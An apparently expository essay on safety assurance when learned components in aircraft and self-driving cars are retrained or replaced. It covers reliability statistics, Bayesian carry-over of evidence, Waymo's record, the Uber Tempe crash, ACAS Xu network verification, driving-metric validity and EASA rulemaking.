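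Some claims in a safety case are about how rarely something happens, and operating experience is the most direct evidence for those. Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, engineers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

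*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The 3,000 encounters that limited the aircraft detector's miss rate to one in a thousand came from this rule.

For the most critical aircraft functions, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), for which the rule requires 3 billion hours of testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this failure rate would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours, so the test would take the entire service lives of 30 such fleets. As usually quoted, the target excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini consider unreasonable where engineers quantify every other risk.

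Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and extended it to fault-tolerant software, which relies on separately written versions failing independently. Containment needs a similar assumption, that the monitor catches the network's real failures at least as well as it catches the faults engineers tested it on.

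A fleet can accumulate enough hours to test a modest target. If the aircraft detector had to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, the rule would require 300,000 hours, which 1,000 light aircraft each flying 100 hours a year would accumulate in three years.

Road deaths fall between these cases. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

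Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects to the choice of 100 cars and calls the 400 years "just silly". A fleet of 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million in a little over five months, so the number of miles is no longer the main obstacle for a large operator. The assumption that the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout is harder to justify. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones is answering, grants that this assumption is normally wrong but finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a record is too short even when every mile counts, it is also too short when some of the miles were driven with different software.

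### Whether the count restarts

Strictly, the count restarts with each retraining, because the formula assumes *n* trials of a single system. Littlewood and Strigini apply this even to repairs. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. If developers retrained the aircraft detector every three months, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would log only 25,000 hours on each version. Even if there were no failures in that time, the developers could conclude only that the rate is below 12 failures per 100,000 hours, while the target is one per 100,000 hours.

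Discarding the old record seems wasteful, though, if engineers have good reason to think the new version is at least as good. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to work out how much of the record can carry over. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete probability distribution for the failure rate and updates it with evidence. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses whichever distribution consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

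In their example, an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, verified safety system backs up the learned parts. The car then needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it needs 476 million. When the developer releases a new version, the distance it has to drive depends on how confident the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

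| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A one-in-a-hundred doubt that the new version is as safe as the old one requires 19 million miles of driving. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even when the old record is counted. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of the old version started from a strong belief about its safety, while the assessment of the new one starts from a weaker belief about how the two compare. A longer record for the old version doesn't necessarily help. Past a certain point, it mostly suggests that the old version was extraordinarily good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

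They also give a reason why the count might continue. If a verified safety system without learned parts catches most failures, the whole vehicle's failure rate could stay roughly constant while developers retrain the network. This would be a considerable benefit of containment, but they call the constant rate only a first approximation, because retraining changes which failures the safety system has to catch.

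### Replacing a proven system with a better one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The new system does the same job as the old one in the same environment. The assessor has some evidence about the old system's probability of failing on a demand, and some confidence that the new one is no worse.

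Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case expected failure probability for the new system is 11%, so the old system's record alone supports very little. After 1,000 representative tests without a failure, it drops to 0.104%, about the old system's bound. More passed tests can never bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor has given no reason to believe that either system is better than that.

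To get past this floor, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, such as some probability that it has no faults. Littlewood and colleagues think engineers can sometimes justify this belief for conventional software. It is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a pedestrian detector that misses a few people in every large test, so the assessor probably can't use the most generous form of carry-over when one network replaces another.

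They also warn that using the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse and thinks the choice cautious. In one of their examples, the old system fails on about one demand in 1,000 on average. After the new system has passed 100,000 tests, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 per 100,000 demands, while the highest rate consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.6 per 100,000.

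The argument depends on confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified that confidence. They suggest that adding monitors to an existing system justifies strong confidence, though not certainty, because the monitors can introduce design faults of their own. Replacing a component with a more reliable one can make the whole system less reliable if the component's specification misdescribes what the system needs from it. A new pedestrian detector might find more pedestrians, as specified, but also make the car brake for people waiting on the pavement, so that other cars hit it from behind.

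*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) similarly argues that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs everything engineers know about the old system. If engineers treat old data as though it came from the new system, then the more old data they have, the more slowly their estimate moves towards the true rate.

A change of surroundings raises the same question. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged car that has driven through a winter and will now drive through a summer in the same city. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence. They leave software changes for later work.

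### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo has the largest published record of this kind. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 against an expected 58. They had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. Of the results that showed a clear difference, the smallest reduction was in front-to-rear injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169.

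These totals combine the miles from every software and hardware release. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and because researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' products when they study a technology such as automatic braking. It assesses the safety of each new release separately, by testing the candidate against acceptance criteria in its safety framework before release, and it argues in its safety case that this process is adequate. The road record then serves as a check on the process after the fact. Waymo claims that the process has worked well so far for earlier releases, not that old miles prove new software safe.

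This is a reasonable use of the record, but it assumes that whatever made the method work for earlier releases also holds for the next one. A pooled average can also hide a bad release. If one version had twice the usual rate of injury crashes and drove 10 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

The argument that the statistics are weak is convincing for deaths. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, yet the company considers it too small for a separate result on deaths. Quartz (2026) put the total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the following three months. If Waymo released new software every three months and restarted the count each time, 50 million miles without a death could show only that a release's death rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, more than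 five times RAND's figure for human drivers.

The argument is getting weaker for injuries. Human drivers would have about ten serious-injury crashes in 50 million of these miles, and a release no better than human drivers would have three or fewer less than 1% of the time. Waymo could probably publish useful injury figures for each major release by now, and it mentions that it could look at shorter periods as the miles accumulate.

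The record is also limited to where the cars have driven. Quartz notes that they use only roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and includes no city with much snow.

### Arguments written to persuade

Critics of safety cases worry about confirmation bias, because the engineers who write the argument already know its conclusion and look for evidence that supports it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists this among the published criticisms, along with poor guidance on building a good argument, weak treatment of uncertainty and dependence on the regulator's culture. A safety case for the 737 MAX could well have included the claim that pilots would quickly re-trim the aircraft, supported by the same assumption that failed.

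Writing the claim down at least lets an outsider ask what supports it, which a readiness level of 9 does not. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The assessor may be an employee of the developer, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. There is also no public certificate, and when the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

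Operating data are a better check because they can contradict the argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how engineers could revise the safety case for an aircraft that uses a learned vision system to taxi. They would record how often the aircraft fails to disengage the system when it should, then use the revised figure to update their estimate of the overall risk. Suppose the safety case started with a failure probability of 1%, based on evidence equivalent to 100 trials, and the aircraft then failed to disengage the system on 10 of 500 occasions. The estimated failure probability would rise to 1.8%, and engineers would need to re-examine any claim that depended on the 1% figure.

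### Evidence that comes only after exposure

The other main criticism is that operating evidence comes from exposing people to the risk, and the first passengers and pedestrians bear it before anyone has the evidence. A system that fails at exactly the rate *p* will, on average, fail three times in the 3/*p* trials that the rule requires, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would be expected to kill three people in the 275 million miles of RAND's test.

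One reply is that people are already exposed to the risk from human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument holds only if the cars are safer from the start, and the early miles can't yet show that.

Another reply is that operators can expand deployment in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of safe operation over the next period. A rough version uses the rule above that, after *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* per mile. At that limit, the operator should expect 0.3 failures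 over the next *n*/10 miles. If each stage adds a tenth to the total mileage, a fleet would need about 59 stages to get from 1 million miles to 275 million.

Staging limits the harm from a bad system, but the first million miles still need another justification, such as simulation, closed-course tests or a verified safety system. As Strigini says in his exchange with Jones, confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people could justify beforehand. Retraining the network between stages also makes the next stage harder to justify, because the operator has to discount the earlier network's record, which was supposed to permit that stage.

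## Whether new hazards stay near the changed part

The four answers differ on how far a change's effects spread. Reassessing only the affected area works if engineers can find where the effects end. Containment works if dangerous effects pass through a point where a monitor can catch them. A safety case stays valid if its owners can tell which claims need re-examining after a change. If effects regularly appeared in parts that nobody had connected with the change, only reassessing the whole system would be safe.

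An interaction hazard is a danger that arises from how parts work together, even though each part meets its own specification. A new or replaced component can create one in at least five ways.

| What happens | Example |
|---|---|
| A later part suits the old part's errors | A tracker waits for four frames because the old detector often raised false alarms, so it reacts late to a cyclist whom the new detector finds at once |
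| Engineers switch off an older safeguard | A factory disables a pressure trip because the new controller keeps setting it off |
| Outputs feed back into inputs | A steering network drifts towards the kerb, and its camera then gives it a view that its training data hardly contained |
| Delays grow | A new detector takes 0.3 seconds longer, and at 50 km/h the car travels another 4 metres before it brakes |
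| A person's role changes | A driver who used to steer now only watches, and looks away |

An engineer who follows the component's output from part to part should come across old thresholds and added delays, because they lie along the data's path. Feedback that passes through the road or the sky and changes in the driver's attention are harder to find this way, because a wiring diagram doesn't show them.

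### Why the effects might spread

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers can test a valve on its own to see how reliable it is, but whether a stuck valve is dangerous depends on the plant around it. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The sensors on its legs probably gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software took this for a landing and shut down the engines in mid-air. The sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its written requirements, so making either part more reliable would not have helped. Leveson also developed the hazard analysis method that testers later used for the XQ-58A drone.

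This is a strong argument against approving a change after testing only the new part, but a weaker one for reassessing the whole system, because it doesn't imply that every change affects everything. The lander's fault probably involved one sensor signal and the software that read it, and a reassessment of a fairly small area would have included both.

Hazards can also spread because a learned model mixes its input signals, so if one signal changes, retraining can alter the weights of all the others. Sculley and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this the principle that "changing anything changes everything". For example, if a model estimates distance from two sensors whose errors are independent and equally large, the best weights are 0.5 each. If engineers replace one sensor with another whose errors are half as large, the best weights become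 0.8 for the new sensor and 0.2 for the old one. The old sensor now counts for much less, although it hasn't changed, and a fault in the new one shifts the estimate by 80% of the error instead of 50%.

Sculley and colleagues also warn of hidden feedback loops and of "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its developers knowing. These lessons come from maintaining large software products, and "everything" is not literally true. The mixing happens inside the model, and its effect on the rest of the system depends on the model's outputs and on what uses them.

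### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added cameras, radars, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a computer that did all the driving on mapped routes to a production car. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

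The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both worked when a person drove but switched off when Uber's computer did. The companies gave two reasons. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as the Volvo's, so each system might have misread the other's signals. The brake module also could not prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake.

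Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
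| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no track for predicting that the object would cross the road. Classifying objects is a typical job for a learned component. Switching between "vehicle" and "bicycle" may do little harm if the next part of the system uses only the fact that an object is present, but it was dangerous here because the next part depended on a stable label.

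The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking throughout that second would have reduced the impact speed to about 30 mph with this limit, and to about 17 mph without it.

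Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did not respond, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three.

These figures probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and according to the NTSB, the system works for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph and can reduce speed by at most 28 mph. The car was travelling at just over 43 mph when braking would have begun. A full 28 mph reduction would have slowed it to about 15 mph, still far below 39 mph.

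The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. The operator looked down 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB describes such distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, which Uber did not adequately guard against. The new system had turned the driver into a supervisor, and it relied on that supervisor in the same emergencies where the factory brakes would otherwise have acted.

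The crash is good evidence that adding a component can make mature parts of a system less safe, even when those parts still work, but it is weaker evidence that engineers can't foresee where this will happen. Both companies knew the factory braking was off, and any list of affected parts should have included it. The conflict also had a solution, because Uber later made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system drove. Uber's fleet had driven that test route about 50,000 times, but nothing in that experience had forced anyone to look for a solution.

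### Networks in place of a collision-avoidance table

Research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, offers a cleaner comparison because a learned component replaces an older part that did the same job. The system uses the drone's speed, the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". Engineers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified avionics. Researchers trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 MB, to imitate an early prototype of the table. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) cites work in which a network of this kind performed about as well as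 the table in simulation.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, went further and proved properties of the networks. Each network has 300 units that output either their input or zero, whichever is greater. The network is linear once it is fixed which units are at zero, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex solver searches for an input that would break a stated property, splitting the problem into cases only when necessary. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones. For example, the solver proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. It ran out of time on some other checks, and 35 networks broke a property, though this turned out to be acceptable behaviour.

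These proofs each cover one advisory at one moment. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories, each of which changes the situation for the next. The component therefore also needs a closed-loop test, in which its outputs affect its next inputs, as they do in use.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion by working backwards from near-collisions. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to get a finite number of cases, and divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained, which proved the group unreachable,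 or until the aircraft were back at the edge of the system's range, about 11.5 miles apart. If the aircraft reached that edge, they replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding.

Bak and Tran usually found a genuine near-collision within a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors, a drone that responds instantly to commands and an intruder that flies straight. In one encounter, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Such cases are rare. In random simulations of aircraft at the same altitude, they found about 17 in 1.5 million encounters, or one in 88,000. They could prove a rounded version of the system safe when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), but almost no drone flies that fast.

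Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't show whether the networks introduced a hazard that the table didn't have. Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, where the table might have failed too. To show that the replacement created the hazard, someone would have to fly the same encounters with the table.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) made part of that comparison in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checking five of the networks against the tables entry by entry. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57% to 70% of the entries that call for a turn, where the advice matters most. An overall score would hide this difference. If nine entries in ten were "clear", a network that matched 98% of those and 60% of the rest would still match 94% of the table. Not every disagreement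 is dangerous, since a weak left turn may do as well as a strong one.

The tables also have faults, or at least behave unexpectedly. Boniol and colleagues found that several of the properties Katz and colleagues checked on the networks in 2017 fail on the tables. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because Katz and colleagues checked some properties on a single network, while Boniol and colleagues checked most of them on all five tables. Even so, proving that a network has a desirable property doesn't show that it behaves like the part it replaced.

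Results for related networks are mixed. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved simplified horizontal and vertical systems safe in closed loop, within set bounds on how the aircraft move. Looser bounds allowed potentially unsafe encounters. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that networks advising climbs or descents were proved safe after some previous advisories. After another advisory, the network made a dangerous reversal when it advised an aircraft to descend just after sending it upwards. All of these are research versions. The operational system still relies on tables, according to Boniol and colleagues.

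### Replay scores and closed-loop driving

Developers of self-driving cars face the same gap between testing a part and testing it in use. The easier test is to replay recordings of human driving and measure how far the model's output differs from what the driver did. Suppose two models each steer half a degree off, or about 9 centimetres over the next 10 metres. One alternates between left and right, and the other always errs to the left. They get the same replay score because each new frame starts from where the human driver was. On the road, the first stays in its lane, while the second is almost 90 centimetres off course after 100 metres unless it corrects itself.

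Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that models with identical prediction error could drive very differently. Dauner and colleagues (2023), using another simulator, found little or no correlation between prediction error and driving performance.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several structural reasons why a driving model's replay results can differ from its closed-loop results. Replay tests the model in situations that an expert driver got into, not those the model's own driving would lead to. It also penalises safe choices that differ from the driver's, and it usually leaves out how other road users react. Closed-loop results also depend on details of the controller and simulator that aren't in the recordings.

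Newer replay scores can predict driving performance better than older ones, but still imperfectly. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models in the CARLA driving simulator. Their closed-loop measure multiplies the share of each route that a car completes by a factor that falls with collisions and traffic violations. Two older replay scores had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this measure, where 1 would be a perfect match. A new score, which gives more weight to errors at moments when the model is uncertain, reached 0.69, which still accounts for less than half of the variation in the closed-loop measure. The 82 models were variants of one design, some deliberately degraded, so the figures may not apply to comparisons between designs.

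*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods across two benchmarks. The distance between planned and recorded paths didn't predict closed-loop driving at all. A composite score from the NAVSIM benchmark, which covers collisions, progress and staying on the road, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. With only eight methods, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, and some methods still changed places in the ranking. The collision part of the score was a fairly weak predictor, at 0.45, because most methods were already near the maximum. The collision score is therefore less useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model will hit things than the score for progress along the route, which reached 0.83.

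The NAVSIM score did worse in CARLA than Aich and colleagues' own score, and they suspect that it relies on generous assumptions about how other road users behave. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in NAVSIM's first version, the model plans once and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds, while the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. Because this misses compounding errors, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version, which adds a stage with synthetic images that depend on what the car did in the first stage. This is closer to a closed loop, but two stages can't reproduce an error that builds up over a whole journey.

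### Replacements with local effects

The results are much more encouraging when developers replace only one part. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 object detectors into the same self-driving system, with the same tracker, planner and controls. The best detection metric had a correlation of 0.85 with closed-loop driving performance and 0.91 with the number of collisions. A version of another metric that gave more weight to nearby objects reached 0.955 for collisions. Scoring a detector took about four minutes, while testing its driving took three days.

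Several things probably kept the effects so predictable. Every detector produced the same kind of output, a set of boxes around objects, and the planner used them in the same way each time. The simulator supplied the lane and traffic light information directly, so the detectors couldn't affect it. No human had to supervise. Schreier and colleagues also calculated each detector's scores from the situations its own car got into, which removed the main weakness of replay. A developer who scored the detectors on someone else's recordings might find a weaker link between detection scores and driving performance. Because only one planner was tested, nobody knows whether another would have been as tolerant of the same errors.

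A correlation is also weak evidence about rare hazards. If a new detector is better on average but misses people pushing bicycles, its detection and driving scores may both rise.

A replacement part is guaranteed to create no new hazards elsewhere only if it gives the same output as the old part for every input, and gives it on time. From the same starting situation, both parts then give the same advice, which leads to the same next situation, and so on through the encounter. Later parts therefore behave as they did before, however complicated they are.

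Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using simplified open-source systems similar to ACAS Xu and its vertical counterpart. They trained networks on the systems' tables, ran them on every table entry, and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system checks these stored exceptions first and uses the network only if none applies. The horizontal networks matched 99.65% of about 2 million entries, leaving roughly 7,500 exceptions. The vertical networks matched 97.77% of about 36 million, leaving about 800,000. An answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, and the system updates once a second, so delay isn't a concern either.

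A badly trained network would only make the list of exceptions longer. Developers could retrain it as often as they liked without changing the system's advice, as long as they reran the check. "Changing anything changes everything" does not hold here because a table defined the right answer for every case and there were few enough cases to check them all. Both conditions are unusual, and the aircraft detector meets neither.

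Even here the match isn't perfect, because an aircraft's real position usually falls between table entries. The original software blends the neighbouring entries, whereas Christensen and colleagues round to the nearest one, so the copy's advice can differ from the original's between the points they checked. Their tables are much smaller than those of the full systems. An exact copy also reproduces any hazard already in the table.

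Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944 MB table into a decision diagram of less than 3 MB, without using a learned component. The diagram gives exactly the same advice as the table for every entry, but it leaves out the score that the table stores for each possible turn. ACAS Xu needs these scores when several aircraft approach at once, because it combines them to choose a turn that suits the whole encounter. The diagrams can therefore replace the tables only when there is a single intruder. Boniol and colleagues recognised this limit, but a team that compared only the advice would have missed it.

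### Which cases get studied

None of this evidence comes from a random sample of changed systems. The NTSB investigated the Volvo because someone died. Researchers chose the ACAS Xu networks partly because they were available and safety-critical, and then used methods designed to find failures. When a replacement causes no trouble, investigators have no accident to investigate, and the owner has little reason to publish a study. The accident reports would look much the same whether one replacement in a hundred created a hazard elsewhere in the system or half of them did. The reports can show that a hazard spread and by what route, but not how often that happens.

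The driving studies are less selective, because researchers didn't pick the models for having crashed. But they measure only how well one score predicts another in a simulator or, in some of the tests by Aich and colleagues, on small robot vehicles.

In the accidents, the new hazards stayed near the changed part. The Volvo's brakes and operator were in direct contact with the new system, as the 737 MAX's sensor and pilots were with MCAS. This supports reassessing only the affected area, provided engineers count people and disabled safeguards as part of it. But investigators work backwards from a known crash, and every link looks obvious once they have found it. Engineers who define the area beforehand have to choose among hundreds of possible links, most of which will turn out to be harmless.

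## Whether integration tests can show that the rest is unaffected

Engineers can check a suspected link between a new component and an old part through integration testing, which means connecting the two and running them together. They also run regression tests, which repeat tests the system passed before the change, to find out whether the old parts still work. Aircraft makers and carmakers rely on these methods.

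A regression test keeps its old pass mark, so it can miss problems that a new component introduces. Suppose an old test requires a traffic warning to appear on a light aircraft's cockpit display within one second. The aircraft may still pass with a new learned detector fitted, even if the display now shows two symbols for the same glider. The test's author had no reason to check whether a pilot would understand them.

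### From item to aircraft

ARP4754B, SAE International's guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems, has engineers divide the aircraft's functions among systems and each system into items, which are individual pieces of hardware or software. Requirements pass down from the aircraft to its systems to their items, and engineers test in the reverse order. Each stage of testing can expose faults that the previous one couldn't. A bench test with its own power supply, for instance, won't reveal that the detector's computer restarts when the landing light comes on.

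For the software items, engineers follow a more detailed standard, DO-178C. They trace requirements to code, which doesn't work for a network, and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At assurance level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

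Code coverage can reveal missing tests when the program's logic is written in its code. If a program suppresses traffic warnings below 300 feet, a test at 1,000 feet leaves part of the code unused. The coverage report shows this gap, and the engineer can add a test at 200 feet. A neural network runs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. An image of empty blue sky would achieve it without showing how the network handles gliders.

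### EASA's learning assurance

EASA keeps the existing process for the aircraft and adds a second one for the learned part. Engineers usually draw the existing process as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its aim as showing that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". For the traffic detector, the work would go roughly as follows.

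1. Engineers define the "machine learning constituent", which is the network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. They give it requirements and its own operating domain, covering such things as sun angle, haze and the size of a distant aircraft in the image.
2. They collect and label images, and check that the labels are correct and that the images cover the domain without important gaps.
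3. They train the network and record which data and settings produced each version, so that they can later trace an odd result to its cause.
4. They test the trained network on separate data, including slightly disturbed images, and put a limit on how much worse it might perform on new ones.
5. They convert the network to run on the flight computer, document every transformation and show that none of them has degraded its behaviour.
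6. They test the converted network again on the flight computer, then within the detector system and the aircraft.

The limit in step 4 is statistical. If the detector misses 30 of 3,000 independent test encounters, its measured miss rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.4%. The tracker and the safety assessment should both work with the higher figure.

Step 5 can slightly change the network's outputs, and these changes can affect later parts of the system. To save memory, developers often round a network's parameters to 256 possible values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, rounding moves each one by up to about 0.004. A glider that the trained network scored at 0.503 might then score 0.498, and a tracker with a cutoff of 0.5 would ignore it. Engineers can look for such cases by running the original and rounded networks on the same images and comparing their outputs.

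Some of the comparison between the trained and the installed model has to wait until late in the project. EUROCAE and SAE, which write aerospace standards, are preparing one for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, under the draft engineers can't verify item by item that the two models match, so they have to check this after integration into the system or its software. EASA also expects an impact analysis if the developer later changes the computer that runs the network, because the earlier certification does not automatically carry over.

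Nearly all of these steps test the learned component itself. For the parts around it, engineers still use the ordinary system safety assessment, which the draft standard leaves largely unchanged. The committee writing the standard had earlier noted that the conventional systems connected to a learned component may not have been designed to allow for its error rates. For example, an old display computer has a specified response to a missing or corrupt message, but probably has none for a correctly formatted message about an aircraft that doesn't exist. Engineers have to add tests for such false messages themselves.

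The FAA has a different objection, that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, including its expected error and its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly). Measuring sensitivity would help with integration. If engineers know how far a box shifts when the camera vibrates by a tenth of a degree, they can work out whether the tracker will still recognise successive boxes as one aircraft.

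### The state of the rules

None of this is yet binding in Europe. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, the new rules respond to the EU's AI Act and extend to areas such as aerodromes. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with other techniques to follow. EASA (2026) gave the publication dates in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the committee responsible for ED-324, lists the standard's progress.

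| Document | What it covers | State |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07, the first proposed rules | Assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or works with them | Published 10 November 2025; EASA had not answered the comments by September 2026 |
| Second proposal | The same framework applied to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules) and advanced automation | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
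| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing and assuring machine learning, at levels C and D | Still a draft in late October 2026; target date 31 December |

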